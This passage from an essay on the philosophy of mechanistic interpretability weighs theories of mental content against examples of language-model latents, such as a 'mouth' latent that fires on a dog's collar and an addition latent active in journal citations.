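Fodor's solution relies on how the causes depend on each other and doesn't need normal conditions or functions. Cows cause the state only because they look like horses, so if horses didn't cause it, cows wouldn't either. But if a person learned to recognise cows in the dark, so that cows no longer caused the state, horses still would. Because the dependence runs in one direction, the state means "horse". If horses and cows caused it independently, it would mean "horse or cow".

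*Covariance II* objects that Fodor's argument works only if one breaks the link between horses and the state in a different way from the link between cows and the state. Both animals cause the state through a horsey look. If that look stops causing the state, neither animal will cause it. If only horses change their appearance, cows will still cause it. Fodor therefore has to imagine horses losing their effect because the horsey look no longer causes the state, and cows losing theirs because cows look different.

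Another objection to Fodor's theory applies directly to research on neural networks. Microelectrodes can cause a brain state without horses playing any part, so their link to that state doesn't depend on the link between horses and the state. Steering a latent is the same kind of cause, because a researcher can raise the latent's activity whatever the input. Fodor's theory would have to exclude steering, and it's hard to see how it could without already assuming what the latent means.

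### A collar where the mouth should be

Anthropic ran the SVG code for a drawing of a dog through a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a latent for "mouth and lips". The latent fired most strongly on the code for the left jowl, one of the curves that form the mouth. It also fired slightly at the start of the tail's code, but stopped as soon as the data describing the tail's curve began.

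The researchers then moved the code for the mouth and the tail away from the four circles that make up the eyes, and the latent now fired most on the dog's collar, a red rectangle with rounded corners. Its activation stayed high through the collar's whole definition and continued into the bell. The researchers suggest, without settling the question, that the shape could easily be a mouth in another drawing, or that its closeness to the eyes, in the code or in the picture, might matter.

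Firing on the collar is an error if the latent means "mouth", but correct if it means "rounded red shape near the eyes". The table shows what an investigator would have to find out under each theory.

| Theory | Evidence needed | The collar is an error if | The latent means something broader if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information under normal conditions (Dretske) | How drawings in the training data usually order their parts | Under the usual order, only mouths activate the latent | Other rounded red shapes also activate it under the usual order |
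| Use by later stages (Millikan) | What later layers do with the signal, and which of these uses helped in training | They predict things specific to mouths, such as teeth or a tongue | They predict things that any such shape has, such as rounded corners |
| Functions from learning (Shea) | Which correlation explains why the signal helps the model continue drawings | The correlation with mouths explains it | The correlation with rounded red shapes explains it |
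| One-way dependence (Fodor) | What happens when retraining breaks one of the links | The link with collars depends on the link with mouths, but not the reverse | Each link can survive without the other |

A third description is "probably a mouth, judging by the code so far". Under this description, firing on the collar need not be an error, even though the collar isn't a mouth. Similarly, a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain can be right even if the day stays dry, as long as rain follows about 70 per cent of such forecasts. To test this description, researchers would need to count, across many drawings, how often a shape is a mouth when the latent fires at a given strength.

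Other tests need only this one drawing. The researchers could make the collar blue or give it square corners. They could move the collar's code away from the code for the eyes without changing the picture, or move the collar in the picture without reordering the code. To test whether and how later layers use the signal, they could have the model write a comment naming the shape, once normally and once with the latent suppressed. If the model writes "mouth" normally but "collar" with the latent suppressed, the latent contributed to a mistake. If it writes "collar" both times, later layers either corrected the signal or didn't use it to name the shape.

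The tail counts against the idea that the latent fires on whatever comes near the eyes, since the details of the tail's shape were enough to stop it. Comparing the collar's activation in the two files would help show whether the latent detects mouths or red, rounded shapes. The collar is equally red and rounded in both, so a detector for such shapes should respond about equally. A mouth detector might respond more once the mouth has moved away, because a dog that already has a mouth is unlikely to get another. The comparison would need to control for distance, since moving the curves may have brought the collar closer to the eyes in the code. For now, "probably a mouth" seems the best description, and it also fits the behaviour of the "eye" and "nose" latents.

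### Where inputs differ and the computation is shared

The latent for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 presents the opposite difficulty, because a journal citation hardly looks like a sum, whereas a collar looks rather like a mouth. An account based on inputs, such as Dretske's or Neander's, has to specify something in the text that the latent responds to. The citation contains a volume number but no plus sign, and the 1959 that the model needs to add to it isn't in the text. An account limited to the visible text therefore yields only a list: "a sum such as 36 + 59, or volume 36 of *Polymer*, or a certain kind of table".

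The causal account works better if it includes the input from earlier units. In both the plain sum and the citation, those units supply one quantity ending in 6 and another ending in 9. But then the latent represents a relation between numbers, and numbers don't cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists logical and mathematical relations among the general problems for causal theories.

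How the network uses the feature gives a simpler answer. Later latents help write a number ending in 5, which is correct when the quantities to be added end in 6 and 9. This is true of sums and citations, so one description covers both. But use alone would also fit the broader description "the answer ends in 5", which the inputs rule out for plain sums. An investigator therefore needs to know how the feature is used to explain why the contexts belong together, and which inputs activate it to explain why the feature is no broader.

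Millikan also allows for signals that describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. The addition latent seems to be such a signal, since its activity depends on the two final digits and pushes the model towards the right answer. There may be no distinction in the network between representing the digits and representing the instruction to add them.

### Three views of what features are

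Cappelen and Dever tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage after a neural network gives her a credit score of 550. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what the first number in its output, 13,483, means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself, because only the network as a whole assesses her credit. Researchers who explain networks in terms of features think at least some internal activity has a meaning of its own. They disagree about what sort of thing a feature is. Barez and colleagues list "Interpretation vs. Truth: The Ontology Question" among the field's open problems.

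Some researchers treat features as real variables of the network, which exist whether or not anybody looks for them. The 2022 definition by Elhage and colleagues suggests this view because it defines features by what a larger network would learn, not by what people find convenient. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) come close to this view when they compare features to the cells of an organism. Their swap of addition latents in the citation supports it, because a summary of where the latent had fired before would give no reason to expect the year 1998. Dravid and colleagues (2026) provide another kind of evidence, neurons with close counterparts in independently trained models.

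The main evidence against features being real variables comes from dictionaries, whose latents change with dictionary size. Barez and colleagues also list instability between training runs among the failures of SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that partly randomised dictionaries score almost as well as ordinary ones. These results are stronger evidence against treating latents as features than against features themselves. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, another latent absorbed the first letter of "short", but the model still used the direction for that letter, so the variable existed even though the dictionary had divided it badly.

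Others regard features as summaries that are useful for some purpose. Leask and colleagues (2025) suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, because no size gives a complete list of basic units. Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a unit is polysemantic only relative to a vocabulary. Baker and colleagues take a similar position on the word "representation". They think its three uses suit different research projects and that none is more correct than the others. This view easily explains why "comma" and "punctuation mark" can both be good descriptions of the same activity.

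Our purpose determines which question we ask about a latent and how much detail the answer needs, but not whether the answer is true. The label "references to coffee" may be good enough for sorting restaurant reviews, but the latent responds to "coffin" in the same way whatever we use the label for. Predicting where the label will fail requires knowing what the latent responds to.

On a third view, the basic units are computations, and activations are only their results. Few researchers state this outright, but methods that group a unit's inputs by their sources, such as *DUNE* (2026) and Golimblevskaia and colleagues' CircuitLens (2025), depend on something like it. Landau and Keren reach a related position from philosophy. They argue that what a state represents depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it, so finding its meaning requires the kind of causal analysis that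 mechanistic interpretability provides.

The two latents for green, one used in naming the colour and the other in writing its numerical code, support this view. The addition latent also supports it, because its contexts share the operation of addition. The dog-head unit in InceptionV1 has separate routes leading into it but a shared use, which is a problem for any version of the view that identifies a computation by its sources.

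Describing a computation requires naming its inputs and outputs, which are variables. For addition, these are the two quantities and their sum. One computation can also be part of another, as adding the final digits is part of adding two-digit numbers. Treating computations as the basic units therefore doesn't avoid the question of how finely to divide things.

The evidence best fits a limited version of the first view. Some features are real variables, because a particular computation in the network depends on them and changing them has predictable effects. Investigators choose which computation to study according to their purpose, and that choice determines which variables matter. A feature can be called a real variable only if somebody has tested its effects. If a latent has only a label and a good score, the evidence supports calling it a useful summary, but no more than that.

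### What labels can't show

A single human label doesn't imply a single representation in the network. The word "green" fits both latents above, although they have different functions. "Harmful request" likewise fits several dozen latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. People use one term for these things because they seldom need to distinguish them, but a network may still represent them differently.

The same caution applies when two models seem to share a representation. Huh and colleagues (2024), whose argument Landau and Keren examine, measured how similar each model's activations were for pairs of inputs, then compared these similarity patterns across models. The patterns became more alike as models grew, even between image models and text models. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that the models are converging on a shared representation of reality.

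Landau and Keren object that matching patterns don't determine what either model represents. Suppose two models both give similar activations to horses and to cows on dark nights. One might mistake the cows for horses, while the other correctly represents both as large animals. Their similarities could still match exactly. The measurements also need care, because Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that chance correlations become more common in larger models. When they corrected for this, many reported effects disappeared, although some more local similarities remained.

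Inferring several representations from several labels is also unreliable. "Toy windmill" and "dog's ear" sound unrelated, but the neuron that fires on both may respond to triangular shapes. Sometimes people have no word for what the contexts share, as with high-low frequency detectors before anyone had described them. Several labels are a reason to look for several features, and the investigator can then check whether the unit's effects also require separate descriptions.
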